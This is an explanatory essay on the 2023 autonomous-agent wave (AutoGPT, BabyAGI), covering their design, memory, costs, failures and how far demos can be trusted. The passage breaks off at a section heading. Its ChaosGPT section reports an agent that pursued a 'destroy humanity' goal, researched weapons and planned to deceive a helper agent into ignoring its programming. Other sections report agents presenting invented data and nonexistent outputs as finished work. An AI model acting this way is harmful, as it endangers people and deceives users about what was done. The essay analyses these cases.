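# AutoGPT, BabyAGI and the 2023 wave of autonomous agents: enthusiasm, usefulness and what drove it

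## Language-model agents and the spring of 2023

AutoGPT and BabyAGI are open-source programs that run a large language model in a loop to work towards a goal stated in ordinary English. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, showed AutoGPT to the public on 30 March 2023. Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released the code for BabyAGI three days later. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, less than three weeks earlier. The two programs became the best-known products of the 2023 wave, a burst of open-source autonomous-agent projects and publicity that lasted from late March to about the end of summer. An autonomous agent here means a system that pursues a stated goal over many steps without a person choosing each one.

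The programs of 2023 rarely finished useful work, and public interest fell within months. From late 2024, agents came back as commercial products that write software or operate computers.

### From answering to acting

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers train it on very large amounts of writing, and a good enough prediction of what follows a question amounts to an answer. The text that a user supplies is the prompt. The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; a thousand tokens make roughly 750 words of English. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once. This limit matters for long tasks because the model keeps nothing from earlier requests unless the new prompt includes it.

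Most people encountered these models through the ChatGPT web page, but programmers could also reach them through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. A short script could send GPT-4 a prompt, use the reply, and repeat the process for as long as its owner was willing to pay OpenAI's charge for each call.

A chatbot gives one reply to each message, and the user decides what to do with it. Gizmodo called this the "prompt, response" model. In an agent, a program takes the user's place. It reads the model's text, runs the search or saves the file that the text specifies, and puts the result into the next prompt. This cycle is the agent loop, and the code and prompts around the model are the scaffold. Fast Company Middle East described this design as a layer of traditional software on the front of a language model that uses ordinary loops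 and functions to steer the model towards a general objective, such as finding every YouTube video about the Great Recession and distilling the key points.

By default, AutoGPT asked its user to approve each step, according to *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an April 2023 essay from Latent Space, a newsletter and podcast for software engineers. Only the program's "continuous" modes ran without approval, and the essay warned that these were very likely to go wrong and needed close watching. For a cautious user, AutoGPT was therefore a smaller step up from ChatGPT than the word "autonomous" suggests, since they still had to type "yes" at each step where a ChatGPT user would have typed the next request.

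The pattern behind loops of this kind was already in print. Researchers had found that a model does better on hard problems when the prompt tells it to "think step by step", a technique with the name chain of thought; as Weng (2023) explains in an overview of language-model agents, it breaks one large task into several manageable ones. In 2022 Shunyu Yao and colleagues joined this written reasoning to the use of tools. They named the result ReAct, for reasoning and acting. Suppose that someone asks how old Alan Turing was when he died. A run in the ReAct style could look like this:

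```
Thought: I need the dates of Turing's birth and death.
Action: search[Alan Turing]
Observation: Alan Turing (23 June 1912 – 7 June 1954) was an English mathematician.
```

The model writes the first two lines and stops. The scaffold finds the word "Action", runs the search, adds the result as the third line and sends the whole text back to the model. The model can now produce another thought, another tool call or the answer, which is 41. The reasoning helps the model pick the tool, and the tool's output is a better basis for the answer than a date the model may recall wrongly.

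*List of Autonomous LLM Agent Projects* (Konwinski, 2023) summarised the findings of Yao's group. On question answering and fact checking, access to a simple Wikipedia API countered the model's tendency to invent facts and then build on them. On two tests of interactive decision-making, ReAct did significantly better than systems that had learned by imitation or by trial and error. These tasks were short and had answers the researchers could check, whereas the loops of spring 2023 ran on much vaguer goals. Richards's original demonstration cast the model as an AI that would develop and run businesses to increase its user's net worth, and whether the next step towards that goal was a good one could not be judged from a search result.

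### From GPT-4 to the headlines

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and within days people were treating the chatbot as a business partner. The best-known case was HustleGPT, an experiment that began with a prompt by Jackson Fall and spread quickly online. In *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Kahn (2023) described how people used ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" that generated ideas, wrote the business plan and drafted the marketing. HustleGPT had a goal and a loop, but a person carried out the model's advice by hand, doing the job that the scaffold does in an autonomous agent.

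Richards was working on the same idea in code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, shows that his repository (the online folder that holds a project's code) was created on the morning of 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release, and was once named "entrepreneur-gpt". *Auto-GPT*, an entry on the internet culture reference site Know Your Meme, dates the program's first release to that day and says its original purpose was to see whether GPT-4 could thrive in business if left to act. However, the creation date does not show when the repository became public, and the same entry says the work went mostly unnoticed until the end of the month. Richards was the founder and lead developer of Significant Gravitas, a small company that, according to his LinkedIn page, applied software techniques from video games elsewhere.

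Nakajima got the idea directly from HustleGPT. He was a partner at Untapped Capital, which invests in very young companies, and he had watched people do whatever ChatGPT told them. In *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he recalled asking himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He gave himself a weekend to prototype an autonomous start-up founder. He posted about it on Sunday 26 March, and VentureBeat reported that the post received over a million views.

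A friend who saw the post called the idea "babyAGI", after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual work a person can, and the name stuck. Nakajima also began giving the program goals unrelated to companies. He asked it to make the world a better place, and then to make as many paper clips as possible, a reference to a well-known thought experiment in which a machine with that harmless-sounding goal consumes everything to fulfil it. The program's first output was a proposal to create safety protocols. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, noted this with approval, according to Latent Space. It was weak evidence of safety because, as Kahn reported, Nakajima's original version did not execute anything it proposed. The run shows what text the model produced about paper clips, but little about what an agent with working tools would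 have done. Still, the exercise persuaded Nakajima that he had built a general task-running agent and that acting as a start-up founder was only one use for it.

Accounts of BabyAGI's release differ by a few days, mostly because they refer to different events. The viral post appeared on 26 March, and Nakajima shared a fuller version of the design on 28 March. The downloadable code came later. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as created at 00:40 UTC on 3 April. That was late afternoon on 2 April in Seattle, and Latent Space gives 2 April as the date. Nakajima has since written of "the original BabyAGI from March 2023", which is fair for the prototype but a little early for the code.

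Richards publicly introduced AutoGPT on 30 March, when he posted a demonstration video with a link to the free code and told readers that they could now give the program any task they liked. His repository already existed ten days before Nakajima's post, but that post had reached a large audience four days before Richards showed his demo. Press accounts tended to put AutoGPT before BabyAGI, which is the right order for the code but not for the publicity. Latent Space called the projects independently developed, and the dates are consistent with that. Richards and Nakajima, who had never worked together, both tried to automate an entrepreneur's work within a fortnight of GPT-4's release.

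The business demo of 30 March drew only modest attention. AutoGPT reached a mass audience on 1 April, when Richards posted that the program could write and run its own Python code and so "recursively debug, develop and self-improve". Brevis Research's *AutoGPT*, an anonymous compilation of the launch posts, lists about 4.2 million views for this post and about 40,000 for the demo. The figures are unconfirmed and date from years later, but so large a gap is hard to explain by miscounting. People seem to have shared the post because of the prospect of a program that improves itself.

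Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI researcher and former director of AI at Tesla, accounts for part of the gap. On 2 April he quoted the announcement and called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering, the craft of wording prompts to get good results. He compared a single call to GPT with a single computer instruction, and expected calls to become useful when strung together, as instructions do in a program. If the time Brevis Research gives is right, he wrote this about six hours before the BabyAGI repository existed. VentureBeat later presented the remark as a verdict on both tools. Karpathy was responding to Richards's program, although by using the plural he was plainly anticipating a whole class of them. Within two weeks journalists were using "AutoGPT" as a common noun.

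The early attention then attracted more. According to Know Your Meme, AutoGPT was the top trending repository on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on 3 April, the technology site Motherboard ran an article on 4 April, and the program's name trended on Twitter on 12 April. On 8 April, three developers with day jobs launched AgentGPT, which ran in a web browser and needed no installation. OpenAI was testing plugins that connected ChatGPT to outside services, but these had a waiting list, while the open-source programs did not. Neither Richards nor Nakajima had trained a model or made any advance in machine learning, and anyone with an OpenAI account and the patience to work with Python could run their programs or write a rival.

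Nakajima told Kahn that he was primarily an investor and new to GitHub, and that he was surprised when other developers started running his code. The project's current documentation includes a warning that he has never held a job as a developer. Fast Company Middle East called him a "habitual coder", which is also accurate. He had played with code since high school, once spent a Christmas break learning a web-programming framework, and built tools for himself at earlier employers. BabyAGI was one of the small experiments he had been making, one or two a week, since discovering OpenAI's API the previous August. He made the early ones with no-code tools and later ones with code that ChatGPT wrote for him.

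The general press began covering the agents in mid-April. On 15 April Kahn wrote in Fortune that BabyAGI was "definitely not AGI" but was an important addition to the field. He attributed part of its appeal to its name and to code that was simpler than AutoGPT's. BabyAGI also appeared in a month when some people were calling for a six-month pause in the development of more powerful AI. Kahn's examples of use came largely from what people had shown on Twitter, and included autonomous sales prospecting, research on new products, podcast preparation, and software that an agent had written and debugged. The dangers he listed included cyberattacks and fraud. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, thought the most immediate risk was a large accidental bill from OpenAI.

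### The question

Opinion had split by the end of the month. Latent Space declared autonomous agents the next "killer app" after ChatGPT, and a small-business consultant told VentureBeat that he now had a team of tireless agents at his fingertips. Jim Fan, an AI scientist at Nvidia, called AutoGPT a fun experiment and "nothing more" and said that most of the impressive demos were heavily cherry-picked. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* called the traction of autonomous agents undeniable but their usefulness for real tasks unclear. That doubt carries weight because Sequoia had recently backed LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, and had good reason to sound more confident.

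Did enthusiasm for autonomous agents run ahead of their usefulness in the spring of 2023, and if so, what drove it? The answer to the first question depends on how often the programs succeeded and how much a success was worth, given the money spent on the run and the time spent checking the result. The videos posted that April could not show this, because people rarely post failed runs.

The motives behind the wave were mixed from the start. AutoGPT's first demo promised to make its user richer, and by mid-April Adept AI, a start-up building commercial assistants, had raised $415 million. Yet AutoGPT and BabyAGI were free, and their makers had other reasons to build them. Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution that his automations would be a poor return on his time if he counted only the hours they saved, but were worthwhile once he included enjoyment, learning and deal flow, the supply of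 young companies that come to an investor for money. It is difficult to say which of these motives would have been enough alone.

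## How AutoGPT and BabyAGI worked, and where they broke down

AutoGPT and BabyAGI both ran a language model in an agent loop. In AutoGPT, each reply named a command, such as a web search, which the program then ran. BabyAGI used the replies to answer items on a to-do list, add new items and reorder the list. Most of the failures users reported in spring 2023 arose because each prompt could hold only a little of what had happened so far, and because the programs left so much to the model's judgement.

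### One cycle of AutoGPT

To start an AutoGPT run, the user gave the agent a name, described its role in a sentence and listed up to five goals. The program put these into a long fixed text, the system prompt, which it sent to the model on every cycle. The prompt, which Weng reproduced in full, began with the name, role and goals, followed by five constraints, twenty numbered commands, a list of resources, four instructions on self-evaluation and a template for the reply.

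The agent could act only through its commands, which let it search Google, open web pages, read and write and delete files, copy code from GitHub, run Python, generate images and post tweets. Some commands started helper agents to handle simple tasks using GPT-3.5, OpenAI's cheaper and faster model. One command, "task_complete", shut the program down. As in ReAct, the model only wrote the command, and the scaffold ran it.

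The rest of the system prompt instructed the model to make decisions without the user's help, prefer simple strategies with "no legal complications", criticise its own work and remember that every command had a cost. It also gave a short-term memory limit of about 4,000 words and instructed the model to save important information to files immediately. The model had to reply in JSON, a standard text format for structured data, with separate fields for thoughts, reasoning, a plan, criticism, a summary to speak aloud and the next command.

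Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, an analysis that the company Jina AI published on 13 April, printed one step from an agent named VueGPT. Its role was to create websites with Vue JS, a toolkit for building web pages, and the job was a to-do-list site. Under "thoughts", the model proposed to look for updates to Vue JS before starting. Its reasoning was that the latest version would have the newest features and bug fixes. The plan had three points: check for updates, install any that existed, and otherwise start on the site. Under "criticism" the model wrote "None". In the format that Weng reproduced, the part of the reply that made something happen would have looked like this:

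```
"command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "VueJS latest version update"}
}
```

The scaffold had to find this command in the model's text. A missing bracket or a stray sentence could make the reply unreadable to a program, so AutoGPT ran several repair routines before giving up on it. Weng noted that a lot of AutoGPT's code dealt with this parsing.

The program then waited for VueGPT's user to type "y" to approve the search, "y -5" to approve five commands in a row, "n" to quit, or a comment. If the user typed a comment, the scaffold skipped the search and gave the comment to the model on the next cycle. An attentive user could therefore steer the agent, even though the system prompt specified "no user assistance".

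Continuous mode removed this pause. The user turned it on by adding a word to the start command and stopped it with Ctrl+C. AutoGPT's developers wrote in their April instructions for version 0.2.2 (the README) that the mode was "NOT recommended" and might cause the AI to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". For tasks with high security requirements, they recommended a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps damage away from the real one.

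Once the user had approved the search, the scaffold ran it and turned the output into a line of text beginning "Command google returned". It added this line to the history of the run. It also saved the model's reply, the result and any comment in a separate store, which the developers called memory. After that it composed the next prompt:

```
ask the user for a name, a role and up to five goals
repeat:
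    prompt  = role, goals, rules and list of commands
              + stored memories similar to the latest messages
              + as much recent history as fits
              + "determine which next command to use"
    reply   = model(prompt)
    command = extract the command from the reply
    unless in continuous mode:
        wait for the user to approve, comment or quit
    if command is "task_complete": stop
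    result  = run(command)
    add the reply and the result to history and to memory
```

The third line of the prompt, "as much recent history as fits", caused a lot of trouble. In code that circulated that spring, the prompt and reply together were limited to 4,000 tokens, and the program reserved 1,000 of them for the reply. The system prompt, the date and up to ten retrieved memories could take another 2,500, leaving as little as 500 tokens, about 375 words, for recent history. The program added messages starting with the newest and stopped at the first one that did not fit. A single long list of search results could therefore keep all the recent history out of the prompt, including the results themselves, unless the memory search happened to retrieve them.

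The 4,000-token limit was for GPT-3.5. The README described AutoGPT as "driven by GPT-4", but in this version the main loop sent its prompts to the model labelled "fast" in the settings, which was GPT-3.5 unless the user changed it. A Packt handbook to the program describes the same arrangement. The developers later announced, in the release notes for version 0.4.4, that GPT-4 was the default "once again" and that the program now used it consistently to choose commands. Some people who thought they were watching GPT-4 were probably watching the weaker model. A failed run from that April is poor evidence about GPT-4 unless the person who ran it recorded the settings.

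Nothing in the cycle changed the model. Whatever a run "learned" was text, which had an effect only if the scaffold put it into a later prompt. Xiao compared the repeated passes to a robot that learns from its mistakes, and Richards had advertised a program that could "self-improve". AutoGPT did have commands for analysing, rewriting and testing code.

### One cycle of BabyAGI

A BabyAGI user supplied an objective and a first task. The program took the first task off the list and made three calls to the model. In the execution call, the model received the objective and the task and wrote an answer. In the task-creation call, it received the objective, the answer and the unfinished tasks, and wrote new tasks, one per line. In the prioritization call, it rewrote the whole list in a new order. Latent Space counted four "agents" in the design because it included a function that fetched earlier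 work for use in the execution call. The three that called the model were short functions with different instructions, such as "You are a task creation AI", rather than the separate programs working together that the word "agents" suggests.

```
tasks = [first task]
repeat:
    task    = remove the first item from tasks
    context = names of five earlier tasks, chosen by similarity
    answer  = model(objective, context, task)          # execution
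    store the answer together with the task's name
    tasks   = tasks + model(objective, answer, tasks)  # creation
    tasks   = model(objective, tasks)                  # prioritization
```

This was almost the entire program. Nakajima counted 140 lines in the first release, of which 105 were code and the rest comments or blanks. Latent Space put AutoGPT at about 7,300 lines, roughly fifty times as many, and counted 50 settings to BabyAGI's ten. AutoGPT needed the extra code for its commands, speech, and choice of databases and models. BabyAGI was easier to understand and copy, though it had grown to about 800 lines by the time Latent Space measured it.

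Another reason for the small size is that the original had no commands, so its execution "agent" could only write text. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which rebuilds the program with LangChain components, describes it as an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks". Nakajima's version could run up an OpenAI bill, but it could not delete files or post tweets. It also could not look anything up, so if the task was to find today's temperature, the model could only promise to find it or make up a figure.

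### Vector memory

Neither program could fit its whole past into a prompt, so each had to choose which old text to include. They did this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a piece of text, such that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programmers treat the list as a vector, a point or direction in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and measure how alike two texts are by the angle between their vectors:

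```
similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)
```

The dot product a · b is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |a| is the length of a. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and the objective "write a weather report" were (0.8, 0.6). A stored task about wind speed at (0.6, 0.8) would score 0.96, and one about booking a venue at (0.8, −0.6) would score 0.28. Nearest-neighbour search computes these scores and returns the few stored items with the highest ones. A vector database, such as the commercial service Pinecone that BabyAGI used, does this quickly for very large collections. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes how the program stored the results of its tasks as embeddings and retrieved them for context.

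Xiao argued that a vector database was far more than AutoGPT needed. A run of a thousand steps would be very expensive, so the database would seldom hold more than a few thousand items. A brute-force comparison of a query with 10,000 vectors of 256 numbers each takes less than a second, while a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. Latent Space also wondered why everybody used the vector database Pinecone to store about ten things. The criticism is fair, although by version 0.2.2 AutoGPT's default store was an ordinary file on the user's computer. An oversized database made the programs harder to set up but would not have made them fail.

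The search results were a worse problem. In the code printed in LangChain's guide, the program compares stored items with the objective and passes on only the task names of the five best matches. If an earlier call had dealt with wind speed, the execution call would receive the name of that task but not the figure. Because the objective stayed the same throughout a run, so did the query, regardless of the current task. *Build a Search Engine, Not a Vector DB*, published later by Elicit, a company that makes AI research tools, makes the general point in a heading, "Vector databases aren't memory". Similarity search finds text that resembles the query, but an agent often needs something else, such as the last thing that went wrong.

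AutoGPT did pass on the full text of its memories, and it searched them using the latest messages instead of the goals. The developer Anshler, in *langchain-autogpt-with-modified-memory-management*, found that AutoGPT put its latest replies into both the history and the memory, so a search often returned messages that were already in the prompt. The latest messages closely matched their own copies in memory, and these duplicates could use up part of the small space reserved for older events. Anshler's version moved a message into memory only when the history had passed 1,000 words and the message had to be removed from it.

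### How the runs failed

LangChain's *BabyAGI*, a documentation page for programmers, includes the printed output of two runs that show several failures. Both runs used LangChain's rebuilt version of BabyAGI, and the code does not specify the model, so we cannot tell from them how well GPT-4 would have done. They are useful because they show every task and answer, which the videos on Twitter seldom did.

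In the first run, BabyAGI had no tools, and its objective was to write a weather report for San Francisco that day. It made a to-do list and turned to the task of finding the current temperature. The model generated a promise to check an online weather service, which BabyAGI stored as the result before moving on. For the next task, the model's output was that the UV index was moderate, "with a value of 5", although it had no access to any measurement. LangChain's developers presented the run as an example of why agents need tools and acknowledged that it produced no concrete results.

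The model invented the index because language models continue text plausibly whether or not they have the facts, and the scaffold had nothing outside the model that could reject the answer. AutoGPT was meant to do better through its "criticism" field. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written by an investor who had spent an afternoon reading the code, describes this criticism as a second call to the model with a special prompt. In the code from that spring, however, one call per cycle produced both the criticism and the command. The criticism came before the command in the reply and could in principle change it, but it came from the same model, using the same information. VueGPT's criticism was just "None", which caught no errors.

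A separate call might not have solved this. Weng recounts an evaluation of ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with 13 expert-designed tools. A language model grading the answers rated ChemCrow and plain GPT-4 nearly equal, but human chemists grading for correctness and completeness rated ChemCrow far higher. Weng's explanation was that a model without the necessary expertise may not recognise its own flaws. The evaluation graded finished answers rather than steps in a loop, but a loop that relies on self-criticism has the same weakness.

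The computer could catch some of the model's inventions. When the Sequoia author asked an agent to plan a birthday party for a daughter who liked unicorns, it tried to open a nonexistent file named "daughter_preferences.txt". The computer would return an error, and the model could at least react to it on the next cycle. But an invented UV index produces no error, so the agent stores it as if it were a fact, and the chance that the record contains at least one such mistake grows with every step.

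For their second run, LangChain's developers gave BabyAGI's execution call a web search tool and asked for a short weather report. The first answer was effectively that report: sunny, 70 degrees Fahrenheit, light winds and low humidity. Whether or not the figures were right, a person would have checked them and stopped. BabyAGI ran nine more cycles, until it reached the developers' limit of ten. At three model calls per cycle, the run took at least thirty calls, not counting the extra ones the search tool required.

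The program carried on because it had no test for being finished. Nakajima's original ran in an endless loop. LangChain's version could stop when the task list was empty, but the task-creation call refilled the list after every answer. AutoGPT relied on the model to issue a "task_complete" command, which was a weak test because a model may issue it too early or never. LangChain's limit on cycles, like a similar option in AutoGPT's continuous mode, limited spending but didn't check whether the work was done.

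The same run drifted away from its objective. After receiving a forecast, the model proposed tasks on average temperatures, wind and humidity over the past week, then over the past month, then graphs of them, then comparisons between the averages and the forecast. One task called for a graph of the "forecasted" weather over the past week, which makes no sense. None of the lists in this run included writing the report. Every cycle included a prompt to create new tasks, and a model will nearly always find something related to add. Each new task was closely related to the one before, so the list could move far from the objective in steps that each seemed reasonable. The prioritization call was supposed to prevent this, but it also relied on a model that had no measure of how much a task would contribute. The model had to write out the whole list every time, and as the list grew, the text broke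 off in the middle of the last item.

Vague goals made drift more likely, but AutoGPT's system prompt discouraged the model from asking the user to clarify them by telling it to decide independently. The user could type a correction at any pause, but had to notice the mistake first. GPT-Engineer, another 2023 project, first told the model to list what was unclear in a request and ask the user about it. In Weng's example, a request for a Super Mario game, the model asked about characters and levels before it wrote any code.

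BabyAGI didn't check whether tasks had been done, so it also accepted two answers that referred to a nonexistent graph. The agent had a search tool and a tool for writing to-do lists, but nothing that could draw. When the task was to create a graph of the past week's weather, the model answered with "A graph showing the temperature, wind speed, and humidity", followed by the place and the period. On the next task, the model wrote that the forecast could be seen in "the graph created".

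Finally, the run repeated a task. Its fifth and tenth tasks, worded identically, were to research the average wind speed over the past month, and the answers were 3.2 and 2.7 metres per second. LangChain's developers had set the model's randomness to zero, so the difference probably came from different search results or a changed prompt. The earlier answer had no effect on the later one, as one would expect from the retrieval code, which passed on task names but not findings. Nothing compared new tasks with completed ones.

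AutoGPT also repeated itself, and this cost its users more. Xiao cited tweets about runs that were still looping after a whole night, and Bontinck (2023), in *Unpacking AutoGPT*, a consultant's assessment from 17 April, found that the program got stuck in infinite loops "quite often", though neither gave a rate. Lost context explains some of these loops. If a failed search has dropped out of the prompt, the model is likely to choose it again because nothing in the prompt shows that it failed.

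Xiao gave another explanation, likening AutoGPT to a programmer with a very small language. Success depends on which functions the language has and how well the model can break a job down into them, and the agent gets stuck if either is inadequate. This fits Sequoia Capital's example of an agent that tried to open a tweet, received an error that meant it had no permission, and did not work out that it might have to log in. A longer memory would not have helped, because the agent would still have lacked access. Weng also listed difficulty changing plans after an unexpected error as a limitation separate from the finite context window. Both causes were probably at work, but a report that an agent looped is not enough to identify which one was responsible.

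The remedy is different in each case. Bontinck expected AutoGPT to become more useful as it supported more small tasks, and the number of approved plugins, add-ons that supply new commands, rose from two to almost 20 in two weeks. The Sequoia author welcomed more plugins but proposed temporarily removing some of the most powerful commands, because agents that wrote and ran their own code got stuck more often than they produced something that worked. The weather runs suggest that tools could fix only some of the failures. With a web search, the program found real forecasts instead of inventing a figure, but it still did not write the report or stop. The Sequoia author concluded that developers would also have to wait for better models, and suggested training models on records of agents' runs.

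### The $14.40 task

All these extra steps cost money, because each needed at least one paid call. Xiao's estimate of the price of a task became one of the best-known figures about AutoGPT. He assumed that every step filled GPT-4's context window of 8,000 tokens, with 80 per cent of them in the prompt and 20 per cent in the reply. OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens for prompts and $0.06 for replies:

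```
prompt:   6,400 tokens × $0.03 / 1,000 = $0.192
reply:    1,600 tokens × $0.06 / 1,000 = $0.096
one step:                                $0.288
50 steps: 50 × $0.288                  = $14.40
```

The prices and the window size are facts, but the full window, the 80/20 split and the 50 steps are assumptions. Xiao wrote that an average of 50 steps for a small task was "not uncommon", but gave no data for it. The total is proportional to the number of steps.

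His own example suggests that his estimate of the cost per step is too high. VueGPT's printed reply is little more than 100 words long, whereas 1,600 tokens would be about 1,200. Even with JSON punctuation and a spoken summary, 300 tokens is a generous allowance. The estimated prompt may also be too long, since the code described above never sent more than about 3,000 tokens in its main call. The table shows how these changes affect the cost for a user who had set the program to use GPT-4 throughout.

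| Tokens per step | Cost per step | Cost of 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6,400 in, 1,600 out (Xiao) | $0.288 | $14.40 |
| 6,400 in, 300 out | $0.210 | $10.50 |
| 3,000 in, 300 out | $0.108 | $5.40 |

Using GPT-3.5 in the main loop would have cost even less. But Xiao left out the extra calls that some commands made, for example to summarise a web page. A reasonable range for a 50-step run on GPT-4 is a few dollars to about $15, with $14.40 at the top end.

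The estimate also assumes that the run ends. At ten seconds a call and $0.288 a step, a loop left unattended for eight hours would take 2,880 steps and cost about $830. Real runs would be slower, because searches and downloads take time, but the example shows why AutoGPT's developers told users to set a spending limit with OpenAI. In the same list of limitations, they wrote that the program might not do well in complex business situations, and added, "if it actually does, please share your results!" The cost per successful task is a separate figure, because it has to include the failed runs.

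### Whether a solved task could be saved

Xiao's more original complaint was that AutoGPT didn't save its solutions for reuse. If it spent $14.40 finding a Christmas recipe, finding a Thanksgiving recipe would cost the full price again, even though only one word of the procedure had changed. In ordinary software, a developer works out a method once and then runs it cheaply as often as needed. Xiao wrote that AutoGPT could not "serialize" its chain of actions, meaning save it as a function that a user could call again with a different festival.

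The README and the list of commands only partly support Xiao's claim. An AutoGPT user could save the agent's name, role and goals in a settings file and reload them. The agent could write its findings to files, and it could write and run Python programs, which stayed on the computer after the run. If the job was to rename a thousand photographs, the script it wrote was the reusable function Xiao wanted, and running it again needed no call to GPT-4.

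AutoGPT could not save a procedure made up of its own commands, such as running a search, opening a page and summarizing three results. It had no command for recording such a sequence or marking which part could change. Its memory did not solve this problem. With most of the available stores, including the default, AutoGPT erased the memory at the start of each run, so its "long-term memory" did not carry over from one run to the next. Users of one database, Redis, could turn off the erasure and load documents into memory before a run. With any other store, users had to load documents during the run. Loading documents gave the program more text to search, but the model still had to choose every step afresh.

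Xiao's recipe example also makes replaying steps look easier than it would be for many tasks. A search for Thanksgiving recipes returns different pages at different times, so a recorded instruction to open the third result could lead to a shop or an error. Someone has to decide which steps are fixed and which need judgement, and that is much of the work of programming. A saved procedure is useful only if the original run was correct, and AutoGPT had no reliable way to tell whether it was.

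Nakajima later rebuilt BabyAGI around stored functions. He moved the original to an archive, with a copy from September 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *BabyAGI* entry. The new program keeps functions in a database, tracks the dependencies between them, and loads and runs them when needed, according to SourcePulse's *babyagi* summary. This provides much of what Xiao found lacking in AutoGPT, at least for tasks that a developer or a model can write as code.

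## Demonstrations and reliable capability

A demonstration shows one success, which proves that a result is possible but doesn't show how often it occurs. A system has a reliable capability if it succeeds on a stated class of tasks at a stated rate, measured over all attempts. Anyone claiming that AutoGPT could reliably research a product would have to define which products count, decide in advance what a correct report must contain, run the program many times and publish the failures along with the successes.

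Accuracy is only part of reliable capability. Princeton's *Benchmark* page on GAIA, a 2023 test of AI assistants, lists reliability separately. Its reliability measures include whether repeated runs agree, whether the agent's stated confidence is justified, and whether changing a task's format disrupts its performance.

In April 2023 the public evidence about autonomous agents consisted almost entirely of demonstrations. Systematic tests followed from June onwards.

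### Five demonstrations

In his first demonstration, Richards told AutoGPT to increase its user's net worth. The program went on suggesting "Increase net worth" to new users as an example goal, as a transcript on longform.social shows. The demonstration showed that the program could turn such a goal into plans and commands, but accounts from that spring don't give a balance from before and after a run. This suggests that users had no gains to report, since anyone who made money could have proved it with a bank statement and had good reason to post it, though some runs may still have made money.

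In his 2023 Fortune article, Kahn collected uses of agents from Twitter, including sales prospecting, which means finding likely customers and a way to contact them. The visible result of this work is a list of names and addresses, which looks the same whether or not the people exist. The user would have to write to the addresses and count the replies to find out if the list was any good, and the examples didn't include such counts. Kahn also described BabyAGI as able to plan and automatically carry out a campaign to gain Twitter followers, although Nakajima's original program could only write the plan.

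In one product research demonstration, a Twitter user had AutoGPT search the web for makers of waterproof shoes, look at reviews and write a report on the companies. The program finished the report, but a reader could not tell from it whether the model had made up any of the reviews, shoes or companies, and people who want market research often don't know the market well enough to notice.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, first wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished nothing at all. He then called this not quite fair, because some users reported that it was good at market research and faster than working with GPT-4 in the usual way. Those reports have some weight because the users had presumably read the results, but they may not have checked the facts.

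Podcast preparation is the least ambitious of Kahn's examples and probably the most believable. The agent gathers material on a topic and writes notes, which the host can read before going on air, while mistakes are still easy to fix. However, a host could have asked ChatGPT for similar notes, and a video showing only the agent cannot show that the loop made them better.

The most notorious demonstration was ChaosGPT. In early April a user told a modified copy of AutoGPT to "destroy humanity", establish global dominance and attain immortality, and posted a video of the run. Futurism put the video's length at about 25 minutes, and Know Your Meme reported more than 119,000 views within a week. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes the run. In continuous mode, the program searched Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article on the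 Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device that the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It then generated a plan to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. It also started a GPT-3.5 helper agent to do more research, but the helper replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the helper into ignoring its programming. When that failed, it resumed searching Google.

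When Vice wrote about ChaosGPT, the agent's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, but treated the episode as a warning about what individual bad actors might do with later agents.

A single run of ChaosGPT was enough to show that AutoGPT would accept a murderous goal and start work on it. The run is weak evidence about how dangerous GPT-4 agents were, because The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that it used GPT-3.5. We also don't know how many runs the user made before filming this one, or how AutoGPT had been modified.

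A reader commenting on *On AutoGPT* wrote that people were streaming their trials in AutoGPT's chat rooms around the clock, and that the most common task was "make paperclips". Such a goal is entertaining to watch an agent pursue, but it has no end point that anyone could check.

### Why a few successes prove little

Suppose that an agent succeeds in 5 per cent of attempts, which would be a poor rate for any tool. If s is the chance of success in one attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − s)^k, so:

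```
P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − s)^k

s = 0.05, k = 50:   1 − 0.95^50 = 1 − 0.077 = 0.923
```

Impressive videos of AutoGPT would have appeared whether the program was good or bad, because many people tried it and could post their successes. If an agent succeeds on 5 per cent of attempts, 50 users trying it once each have a 92 per cent chance of producing at least one success. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the chance is 39 per cent with 50 attempts and 99 per cent with 500. AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub in early April 2023, so people must have run it far more than 500 times.

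A viewer therefore learns very little from one video of a success. Suppose the viewer is unsure whether the agent succeeds 5 per cent or 50 per cent of the time. If various users make 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 92 per cent at the lower rate and almost 100 per cent at the higher. Seeing the video should raise the viewer's odds on the higher rate by a factor of only 1.08. A log of all 50 attempts would settle the question, because it would probably contain two or three successes at the lower rate and about 25 at the higher.

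The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that attempts don't affect each other. But users chose their own tasks, and those who wanted a good video could pick an easy one. They also judged the results themselves, often without checking them, so a posted success is less informative than the calculation implies.

Demonstrations are still useful. If nobody has ever seen a program debug its own code, one verified case is important news, and it justifies building a test to measure how often the program does it.

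### Small errors over many steps

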